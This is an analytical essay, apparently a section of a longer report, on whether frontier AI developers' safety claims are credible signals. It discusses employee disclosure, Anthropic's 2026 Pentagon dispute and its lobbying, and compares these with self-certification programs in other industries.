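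Employees can also reveal publicly that a company is breaking its safety promise. In the worked example of a reversed signal, no insincere developer makes the promise once the chance of exposure reaches 25%. If 30 employees know the company is skipping its tests, and each independently has a 1% chance of saying so in public, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Staff can therefore prevent a reversal even when each of them is unlikely to speak out.

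The result depends heavily on how willing employees are to speak. If each employee's chance of speaking falls to 0.5%, the chance of exposure drops to 14%, and more than four in five insincere developers make the promise again. The developer can also limit the number of people who know. If only ten people know and each has a 1% chance of speaking, the chance of exposure is just under 10%, which is low enough for every insincere developer to make the promise.

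The calculation optimistically assumes that employees decide independently. They talk to one another, depend on the same managers and often own shares in the same company, so if one has a reason to keep quiet, the others probably do too. The calculation also assumes that outsiders will recognize a breach when they hear of it. An employee who says "We skipped the tests we promised" is making a clear accusation, but "We are not being careful enough" is an opinion that a developer can dispute without admitting to anything.

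### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and announced it in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year for its safety reputation, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

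Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he did not accuse it of breaking a safety promise. But he worried that it would have to cut corners if it stayed under pressure to race. He also told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

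If a critic could have made a damaging accusation but says he saw nothing to support it, his statement is fairly good evidence in the company's favor. But Coxon had worked at the company for only four months, on pretraining, so he may not have been in a position to see a breach.

Coxon's warning was more credible because he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). Someone who cared mostly about money could have waited until November and then resigned with the same message. By Spence's reasoning, the early departure is informative because an insincere critic would have been less willing than a sincere one to give up the shares. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he attacked that company too.

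Public resignations can also bring rewards. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of Coxon's posts within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. If fame, speaking invitations or a book contract regularly followed such announcements, audiences would have to discount them as they do a developer's profitable promises. One case is too few to suggest that such rewards are regular.

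Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees of AI developers tend to be more concerned.

Some skeptics suspected a stunt to promote the coming share sale. State of AI argued that this was unlikely, because no bank selling a company's shares would want the company's head of alignment to announce, a few weeks before the sale, that there is no plan. Nolan noted that Anthropic's later filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission did acknowledge concern about existential risk even "within our organization".

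Anthropic's tolerance of such statements is some evidence that its safety claims are sincere. Letting safety staff speak freely should be riskier for an insincere developer, as the sorting condition requires, because an employee might reveal, for example, that it was secretly skipping tests. However, Hubinger and Marks were talking about the danger of AI in general, which Anthropic's leaders already discuss in public. The evidence would be stronger if an employee had described a specific failure by Anthropic and kept their job.

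Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. paddo concludes that the two men had agreed on the facts all along but disagreed about what a responsible company should do if it expects less careful rivals to go ahead anyway. A developer might keep building because it sincerely believes it is the safest of the competitors, but one that keeps building for the money could give the same reason. Even staff, who can report what happens inside a company, may not be able to tell which kind of developer they work for.

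The resignation doesn't seem to have done Anthropic lasting financial harm, since investors readily bought its shares in November. This outcome is weak evidence about whether staff can discipline a developer, because Coxon had not reported a broken promise.

### What could keep staff quiet?

Contracts are one obstacle to former employees criticizing a developer publicly. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI said it would stop using these terms and release most former employees from them.

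Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. After discussion on the forum LessWrong in 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained them. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In both cases, outsiders had been drawing conclusions from former employees' silence without knowing that some of them had promised to stay silent. Such terms do the most damage when they are secret, because outsiders can't take them into account.

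Owning shares can discourage employees from speaking up even without a contract that forbids it. An employee who owns $5 million of a company's stock and thinks a disclosure would reduce its price by 10% expects to lose $500,000 by speaking up. Unvested shares also give employees a reason to stay in the job. Coxon was unusual in having no Anthropic shares to lose, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. A stock market listing may weaken these incentives over time, because employees who can sell their shares on the open market don't have to wait for the company's permission to cash out and leave.

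Under Anthropic's filing, employees other than the co-founders will also receive a special class of shares that carry votes on certain limited matters but have no financial value. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. How much protection this offers depends on why employees joined. Those who care about safety could defend the company's mission against a weak trust, but a staff that came mostly for the money could vote down a trust that had put safety first.

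Selective hiring may be the hardest obstacle for outsiders to detect. An insincere developer could hire people who care about safety in a general way but trust its leaders, or people who care more about the research. It would still have a large safety team, and it wouldn't need contracts to keep them quiet. Amodei has described hiring for ability, saying "talent density beats talent mass" and emphasizing senior people and physicists who learn quickly. Hiring for ability isn't meant to weaken the check that employees provide, but fast growth may weaken it anyway. When Anthropic's team roughly tripled in less than a year, about two-thirds of its staff had to be newcomers, who would know little about how the company had behaved before they arrived.

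People who believe in their employer can also be the slowest to criticize it. An essay quoted in White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* argues that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company really believes them, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision". List and Momeni found something similar among the workers they studied, who behaved worse when they had reason to feel good about the firm. A researcher who is sure that Anthropic is the best hope for safe AI could think skipping a test is justified if it helps the company stay ahead of OpenAI. Coxon told Axios he had noticed what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

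AI may soon reduce how much employees can see of a developer's work. Anthropic warns in its filing that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It says it could therefore lose visibility into its own operations. If 30 people once knew how a test was done and now three people supervise the models that do it, there are fewer potential witnesses. Developers would also have less reason to please researchers whose work the models can do. A safety reputation may then matter less for recruiting and keeping researchers, and employees may become less of a check on the developer's safety claims.

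### Should safety-minded people join these companies?

People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether to work for the companies that build it. Those in favor say that careful people can do the most good where the most powerful models are, because they can study those models, influence decisions about them, and warn the public if something goes wrong. They also say that if careful people stay away, less careful people will take the jobs.

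Critics answer that a safety reputation recruits people to make AI more powerful as well as safer. Coxon came to Anthropic for its reputation and then worked on pretraining, the part of training that makes models more capable. Respected researchers also lend their credibility to an employer that may not deserve it. A large salary, valuable shares and close friends at the company may then make their judgment of it less reliable than they realize.

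The case for joining a company that may be insincere about safety depends heavily on the job. Technical safety research can do good even at an insincere company, because some of it also improves the product. Policy work is harder to do there, because the company has little reason to pay for proposals that would restrict it. Some critics therefore think policy experts would achieve more in government or at an independent institute. The case is weakest for pretraining researchers, because they mainly help one company get ahead, which does good only if that company really is more careful than the ones it overtakes.

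The other main disagreement is about how easily researchers can be replaced. If the next-best candidate is almost as good, whether a safety-minded person accepts or turns down a pretraining job barely affects the company's speed. Exceptional researchers are hard to replace, so their choices matter more. According to Burbano's results, a responsible image may also attract these researchers most strongly.

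Staff can also apply pressure without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Coxon urged researchers to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway" and to "call for different conditions". A joint demand lets the employees most willing to speak up stay at the company. They are the first to go when staff resign individually, and if the company replaces them with people who care less, a broken promise is less likely to become public.

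## Does a safety reputation earn goodwill from governments?

Governments can do more for a developer than customers or recruits can, because they write the rules and decide whom to punish. Lawmakers might regulate a developer with a reputation for safety more lightly, or let it help draft the rules. Agencies might prefer it for public contracts. Prosecutors might treat it more leniently after an accident, since US sentencing guidelines already lower the fines of convicted companies that had an effective compliance program. In 2026, however, the US government tried to cut off Anthropic, the developer best known for safety.

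### Restraint that heads off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* why firms might restrain themselves before any law makes them. Citizens who want a law have to put effort into learning about the problem, organizing and lobbying. If firms do enough voluntarily, the further improvement from a law wouldn't justify that effort, so nobody campaigns for one.

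Suppose a strict AI safety law would be worth 10 to the public and cost developers 8, and that campaigning for it would cost the public 4. Without voluntary safeguards, the public campaigns and comes out 6 ahead. If developers instead spend 3 on safeguards worth slightly more than 6 to the public, the public does better by accepting them than by campaigning, and developers save 5. Maxwell and colleagues set out more general conditions under which both sides gain.

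Developers offer more when the threat of a law is stronger. If campaigning cost 9, the public would gain only 1 from a law, and safeguards worth slightly more than 1 would be enough to prevent it. If campaigning cost more than 10, developers would have no reason to offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, was greater.

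The public loses if it overestimates the safeguards. Suppose it believes they are worth more than 6, but developers skip most of the promised testing and the safeguards are worth only 1. The public doesn't campaign, and gets 1 instead of the 6 it could have had. American factories have to report their toxic releases to a public register, but outsiders can't see an AI developer's testing. The reassuring result therefore applies best to safeguards that outsiders can check.

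A developer that prevents a law from passing also spares its rivals from that law, including those that spent nothing on safeguards. Each developer would rather let another pay for the safeguards, so the wish to avoid legislation explains an industry's joint commitments better than it explains one company's effort to look safer than the rest.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics more often accuse safety-minded developers of wanting strict laws because these would hurt their competitors more than them. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which both sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers supported. The bootleggers in this comparison are AI executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source competitors.

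In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and Meta had built its AI strategy on open models, so these critics had interests of their own.

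Amodei replied to the administration's criticism that October. He wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics", and that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing. He also said the company would not take some risks even if they were profitable. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* read the statement as an attempt to calm investors.

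A developer that lobbies for a law burdening its competitors benefits if the law passes, whatever anyone thinks of its motives. But a developer sincerely concerned about safety would also want such a law, because it thinks careless competitors are dangerous. Support for regulation is therefore consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern, and only the details of the rules a company supports can help tell them apart.

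### SB 53 and the leaked bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and forbids some false statements about catastrophic risk. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $7 billion that October, so those duties covered Anthropic but not the startups it was accused of trying to crush.

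That counts against the capture charge, but it is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such frameworks, so the law required little new of Anthropic and gave it little advantage over the other two. An insincere company in the same position could have endorsed the bill just for the goodwill.

The endorsement was valuable to lawmakers. Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* places the company to the left of most of the industry and to the right of safety organizations. Anthropic's support gives political cover to laws that opponents would otherwise dismiss as attempts to slow AI down, because people privately reason that a policy can't be too toxic if Anthropic backs it. Lawmakers who want that support have reason to listen to the company when they draft a bill. They need an AI company's support more than they need the company to be sincere, so much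 of this influence is also an unconditional return, which the company would get even if its concern for safety were insincere.

A safety reputation has political drawbacks. Leicht recounts that Anthropic's association with Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, repeatedly led to quarrels on social media, and that people in Washington noticed when the company hired former Biden officials.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft did not require outside evaluators to have a license, and it let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. It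 would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

Anthropic's draft looks more like the strategy Maxwell and colleagues describe, in which companies propose moderate rules to avoid stricter ones, than like an attempt to pass a law that only rich companies could comply with. A sincere developer might also have written this draft if it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger.

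A company's private requests are usually better evidence of its aims than its public statements, because they aren't meant to impress the public. But a draft bill is also an opening position in a negotiation, so Anthropic's response to a stronger bill with a real chance of passing would be better evidence of its aims. If lawmakers treat Anthropic's position as the most that industry can accept, as Leicht's account suggests, a weak draft could make stronger bills look extreme.

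### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was an early supplier of AI to the US military, largely through the data company Palantir. It loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such language, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

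President Trump then said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Soon afterward, and hours before the United States went to war with Iran, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that did not include the constraints Anthropic had sought.

On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, according to Bot Mutiny, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth applied the label under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

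Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently barred the administration from enforcing its measures against the company, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Lin struck down the president's ban, the order to contractors, and one of the two designations. She found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's negotiating position, not a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

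The other designation rested on a 2018 law whose cases go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The law defines supply chain risk as the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way, so the department could not be sure the model would work when needed.

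Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

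The two courts disagreed about what the government was penalizing. According to the appeals court, the Pentagon rejected a supplier that would not accept an essential contract term, and the company's support for AI regulation had nothing to do with it. A developer that never mentioned safety would have been rejected too if it had insisted on the same restrictions. According to Lin, the government punished Anthropic for speaking out. Safety branding itself drew a penalty only if Lin is right, and in that case a developer could have escaped much of the penalty by keeping its objections quiet.

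### What did the refusal cost?

The lost contract was worth an estimated $200 million. Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $14 billion a year in February, so the contract would have been less than 1.5% of annual revenue even if all of it had fallen within one year. The designation threatened far more, because it also affected sales to companies that work for the military. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. An investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. dropped a plan to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. Reuters reported that Anthropic says the designation cost it billions in lost business, though Anthropic is suing over its losses and so has reason to estimate them generously.

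The refusal also attracted consumers. Claude's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on February 28, just after OpenAI's deal, as on the day before. But most people use these apps for free, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. It has not disclosed how many business customers it gained or lost because of the dispute.

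Particle News' *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 as It Eyes a Possible IPO*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, put total annualized revenue at $47 billion by about the start of June, more than three times February's $14 billion. Revenue had also grown quickly before the dispute. In October 2025 Amodei reported a rise from $1 billion to $7 billion over nine months, which works out at 24% a month. At that pace, revenue would have gone from $14 billion to about $33 billion in the four months after February. Growth therefore sped up after the refusal, but better models could easily explain this.

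If the dispute cost Anthropic $3 billion a year in sales, the refusal would have paid for itself if it brought in at least a little over 6% of the $47 billion. That is possible, but nobody outside the company can check it. Perhaps nobody inside can either, because a customer that was already considering Claude may not know how much the news affected its choice.

The real loss may also have been smaller than the lost sales. Particle News notes that demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power, so the company could sell the freed capacity to someone else.

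The dispute did not deter investors for long. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the November listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the share sale set a record. The price might have been higher or lower without the dispute.

### Was the refusal a costly signal?

What a decision reveals about a developer depends on what the developer expected at the time. Anthropic could foresee losing the contract, and the department had threatened worse. But Anthropic could not have known how the courts would rule, how many people would download its app, or whether contractors would leave. If a developer expected a decision to lose it money, the decision reveals just as much about the developer even if luck prevented the loss.

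Suppose that on February 26 Anthropic expected to lose 10 units by refusing if the courts upheld the government's measures and 1 unit if they didn't, with even odds. Its expected loss would be 5.5. If it also expected to gain public sympathy worth 4, refusing would leave it 1.5 worse off. An insincere developer would then give in, and a sincere one would refuse if it valued the restrictions at more than 1.5.

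This leaves out what Anthropic would have lost by giving in. Many of its researchers had joined because of its principles, and it would have publicly abandoned two of those principles. Researchers elsewhere were watching too. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity. If the loss from resignations and failed recruitment would have exceeded 1.5, even an insincere developer would have refused to give in.

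The hostage argument applies to this decision, so Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will resist pressure when its staff and the public are watching, but weaker evidence of what it would do if they weren't.

The restrictions were also narrow. According to Reuters, Anthropic's reasons were that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The first is a safety concern, but neither restriction has much to do with whether the company would hold back a dangerous model. The restrictions also still allowed many military uses. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been used in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines.

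### When officials punish safety claims

In its S-1, Anthropic warned investors that its views could make it a political target. It said that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The possible consequences it listed included investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff, and enforcement that similar competitors might not face. It also described a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a risk that the Commerce Department would bring back export controls. The filing doesn't name Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September.

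Lawyers include even remote dangers in such a list, so the warning doesn't show that any of these things is likely. But Anthropic fears selective enforcement even without an accident, so it cannot count on leniency after one. The company nevertheless told investors that it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

Government hostility can make safety claims more informative. In the first worked example (costs of 2 and 9, with full confidence worth 6), half of all insincere developers make the claim when the unconditional return is 5. If a government penalizes everyone who makes the claim by 2, the unconditional return falls to 3 and the claim is again proof of sincerity. It remains so until the penalty exceeds 9, when sincere developers also stop making it.

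This assumes that the penalty falls equally on both kinds of developer. Officials might instead punish only the developers that refuse to drop their restrictions when asked. An insincere developer could then advertise its principles, abandon them in a private negotiation and avoid the penalty. With the same numbers, a penalty of *b* on sincere developers alone gives them a net cost of *b* − 3, compared with 4 for insincere ones. If *b* is more than 7, the claim has a lower net cost for the insincere developer and the sorting condition fails. The Pentagon's demand resembled this case, except that Anthropic's refusal was public, so everyone learned what it had chosen.

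### Different governments, different returns

Anthropic presented itself as the careful developer under both administrations, but officials responded to it differently. Under President Biden, the company agreed to work with the government's AI Safety Institute and took part in a nuclear safety evaluation. The Trump administration also used Anthropic's models at first, but Sacks and others came to see the company as a political opponent, partly because of its hires, its links to a philanthropic foundation and Amodei's criticism of Trump. Some of the apparent penalty for safety branding may therefore have been a response to the company's perceived partisanship.

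California, meanwhile, passed a safety law with Anthropic's support. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the company's fight with the Pentagon could not have taken this form in Europe. The European Union offers developers a modest reward for a safety commitment. In 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI and told developers that signing would reduce their paperwork and make it easier to show compliance with its AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused. Any company that signs and follows the code gets the benefit, whatever its motives, so signing is little evidence of which of the three is most sincere.

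OpenAI, by contrast, reached an agreement with the Pentagon and gained the business that Anthropic had lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force. If so, OpenAI got much of what Anthropic wanted without a fight, but outsiders had to rely more on its word because they had not seen it refuse anything. OpenAI lost ChatGPT users over the deal, and some of its employees dissented openly and sided with Anthropic in court.

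## Have rewarded claims attracted worse firms in other industries?

Frontier AI developers are too few and too new to show statistically whether the rewards of safety branding attract insincere developers. For decades, companies in other industries have been rewarded for claims of good conduct, and researchers have compared companies that made such claims with those that didn't.

If the claimants behaved worse, worse firms may have been keener to make the claim (adverse selection), or firms may have become careless after making it because their new reputation protected them (moral hazard). Telling the two apart usually takes records from before and after the claim. The difference matters because stricter entry rules can reduce adverse selection by keeping bad firms out, but only continued checking can stop good firms from getting worse once they have made the claim.

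### Privacy seals on websites

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals from organizations that vouched for how they handled personal data. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, whose advertising quoted one website that credited the seal with an increase in registrations. The Federal Trade Commission also endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

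*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared SiteAdvisor's ratings of sites with and without the seal, among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The company's software gave a new email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

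| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

About one in 264 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with one in 591 trustworthy sites. Untrustworthy sites were therefore more than twice as likely to make the claim, which is the pattern of a reversed signal. The reversal was mild, since nearly 95% of the sites with a seal were still trustworthy. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, to check whether sites with seals did worse only because they were more complicated and so had more ways to fail the tests.

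TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, but Spence's model predicts that a fee can't separate good sites from bad ones if both pay the same amount. A rival seal program, BBBOnLine, charged almost as much and had a better record. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though the sample was too small for the difference from other sites to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine reviewed applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports.

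TRUSTe also did little to police its members. It revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its income came from the sites it certified, so it lost revenue whenever it turned one away. BBBOnLine's stricter approach limited its business. It had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the program to new applicants.

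TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both facts are compatible with Edelman's result, because TRUSTe's rules were mostly about privacy policies. A site could follow the rules and still send hundreds of emails a week or offer software bundled with spyware. Visitors seem to have taken the seal as a sign of generally good business practices. A buyer who treats an AI developer's published safety policy as a guarantee of things it doesn't cover would make the same mistake.

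The share of the seal's members that were untrustworthy rose from none of the 28 members in January 1998 to 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The 2006 figure includes members outside the sample of popular sites. Edelman had no ratings from the early years, so he applied recent ones to the old membership lists. The rise must therefore come from changes in who belonged, and it can't show whether any site became careless after it received the seal.

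If visitors had noticed the decline, the seal should have lost its value and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors were slow to notice. Reputable companies had founded TRUSTe, and well-known sites such as Microsoft's and eBay's displayed its seal. Until visitors noticed the decline, later members could profit from the trust those companies had built.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

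In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. It specified what procedures firms should have but let them set their own pollution targets.

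King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, as a form of insurance. After an accident, a member could cite the program as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. Firms that were more likely to have accidents therefore had more to gain from this protection. Some fund managers also rewarded firms for adopting such standards.

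To test whether dirtier firms joined, King and Lenox used the public register of toxic releases, which covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's releases with the amount predicted from its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members in 1990. So were firms in dirtier lines of business, large firms and firms with famous brands. The last two groups had an obvious reason to join even if they had no bad record to hide, since they would lose the most if the industry's reputation got worse.

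The evidence that firms deteriorated after joining is weaker. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than other firms. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at how firms changed as they joined or left, but few firms did either, so this test could easily have missed a real difference. Members may also have reported their releases more accurately than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier compared with those firms than they really were.

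The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among firms outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, it did some good by putting pressure on them, but it also shielded the members it was supposed to improve from that pressure.

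Unlike TRUSTe's, the membership did not keep getting worse. Firms that joined later were also dirtier than average, but cleaner firms did not leave to avoid association with them. A program can therefore attract worse firms for years without collapsing, and outsiders can't assume a claim is informative just because respectable companies still make it.

One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, nobody outside the association verified the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

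*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) draws on this research and on a comparison of four trade associations' programs by Lenox and Jennifer Nash. Lenox concludes that a program without explicit penalties is likely to attract bad firms and to let its members slacken. But penalties are hard for a trade association to impose. Antitrust law limits what competitors may do to one another, and because membership is voluntary, a firm that faces punishment can leave. Expulsion therefore works only if outsiders notice that the firm has gone and treat it worse as a result.

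The chemical industry later tightened its program. In 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported the industry's response that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security program now included third-party verification. The 1990s results apply to the original program, which relied on the companies' own word.

### Oil companies' donations and spills

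A company can also improve its reputation by doing something unrelated to the harm it might cause. *Winning us with trifles* (Luo, Kaul and Seo, 2018) studied American oil companies that gave money to good causes. The donations worked somewhat like insurance, because a company's share price fell less after a spill if the company had given generously.

Companies that donated more went on to spill more oil. According to Carlson School of Management's *Luo Kaul and Seo Discovery*, each $100,000 in donations was associated with $160,000 to $1.9 million of damage from spills in the following year. The study was possible because the law requires companies to report oil spills to the government and their foundations' giving to the tax authorities.

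Luo and colleagues found that companies that donated more also had more spills of the kind within their control. If this were simply because big companies handle more oil, donations should also go along with spills the companies could not have prevented. The link appeared mainly in states where citizens had less capacity to hold companies to account, which fits the idea that a good reputation matters most where companies face little scrutiny.

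The order of events doesn't show whether this is selection or deterioration. A company that expects to cause spills has reason to donate beforehand, and a company that feels protected by its donations has reason to take less care. Luo and colleagues say their results are consistent with both. Either way, the donation is a bad sign for a community deciding whether to trust an oil company, but the cause matters a great deal to a regulator, because donations do more harm if they make companies careless than if they come from companies that already were.

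### The Business Roundtable's promise to stakeholders

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement that companies should serve workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. It had 181 signatures. Signing required almost nothing, and nearly all the chief executives signed without asking their boards.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the signatories with other listed companies, weighted so that the two groups were similar in size, finances and other respects. It measured conduct with a database of penalties above $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies. The signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have committed a violation. The gap was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. Signatories also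 emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue.

These gaps did not change significantly after the companies signed, which suggests that companies with worse records were more likely to sign and that signing made them neither better nor worse. The study's main comparison used only one year before the statement and one year after, and the later year was 2020, when the pandemic disrupted business. But the results held when the study averaged two years on each side.

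Another 59 companies signed the statement later, once they could see that it had done the first signatories no harm. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that these late signers had about the same records as companies that never signed, although the data covered only 40 of the 59. This doesn't fit the idea that bad companies sign whatever is easiest to sign. The original signatories may have had more to lose if politicians turned against big business, because they spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying as similar companies and received more in government subsidies.

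*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same statement. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) argue that signing is riskier for a dishonest chief executive, who is more likely to do something that contradicts the statement and be shamed for it. This is the usual form of the sorting condition, in which making the claim is less of a burden for the sincere. They found that signatories had higher scores for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and that their scores on employees and communities later improved. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were also slightly more likely than other companies to end their business in Russia.

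Both studies report that signatories got better scores, but they differ on what the scores measure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite research showing that such scores mainly reflect how much a company discloses and don't track its violations or emissions. On this view, the same companies look responsible in ratings based on what they publish but irresponsible in government records of their violations.

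The penalties are probably better evidence of how a company behaves when few people are watching, though they also depend on where inspectors choose to look. A departure from Russia can't be explained away as disclosure, but the decision was public, and signatories might well keep a promise in public and neglect it elsewhere.

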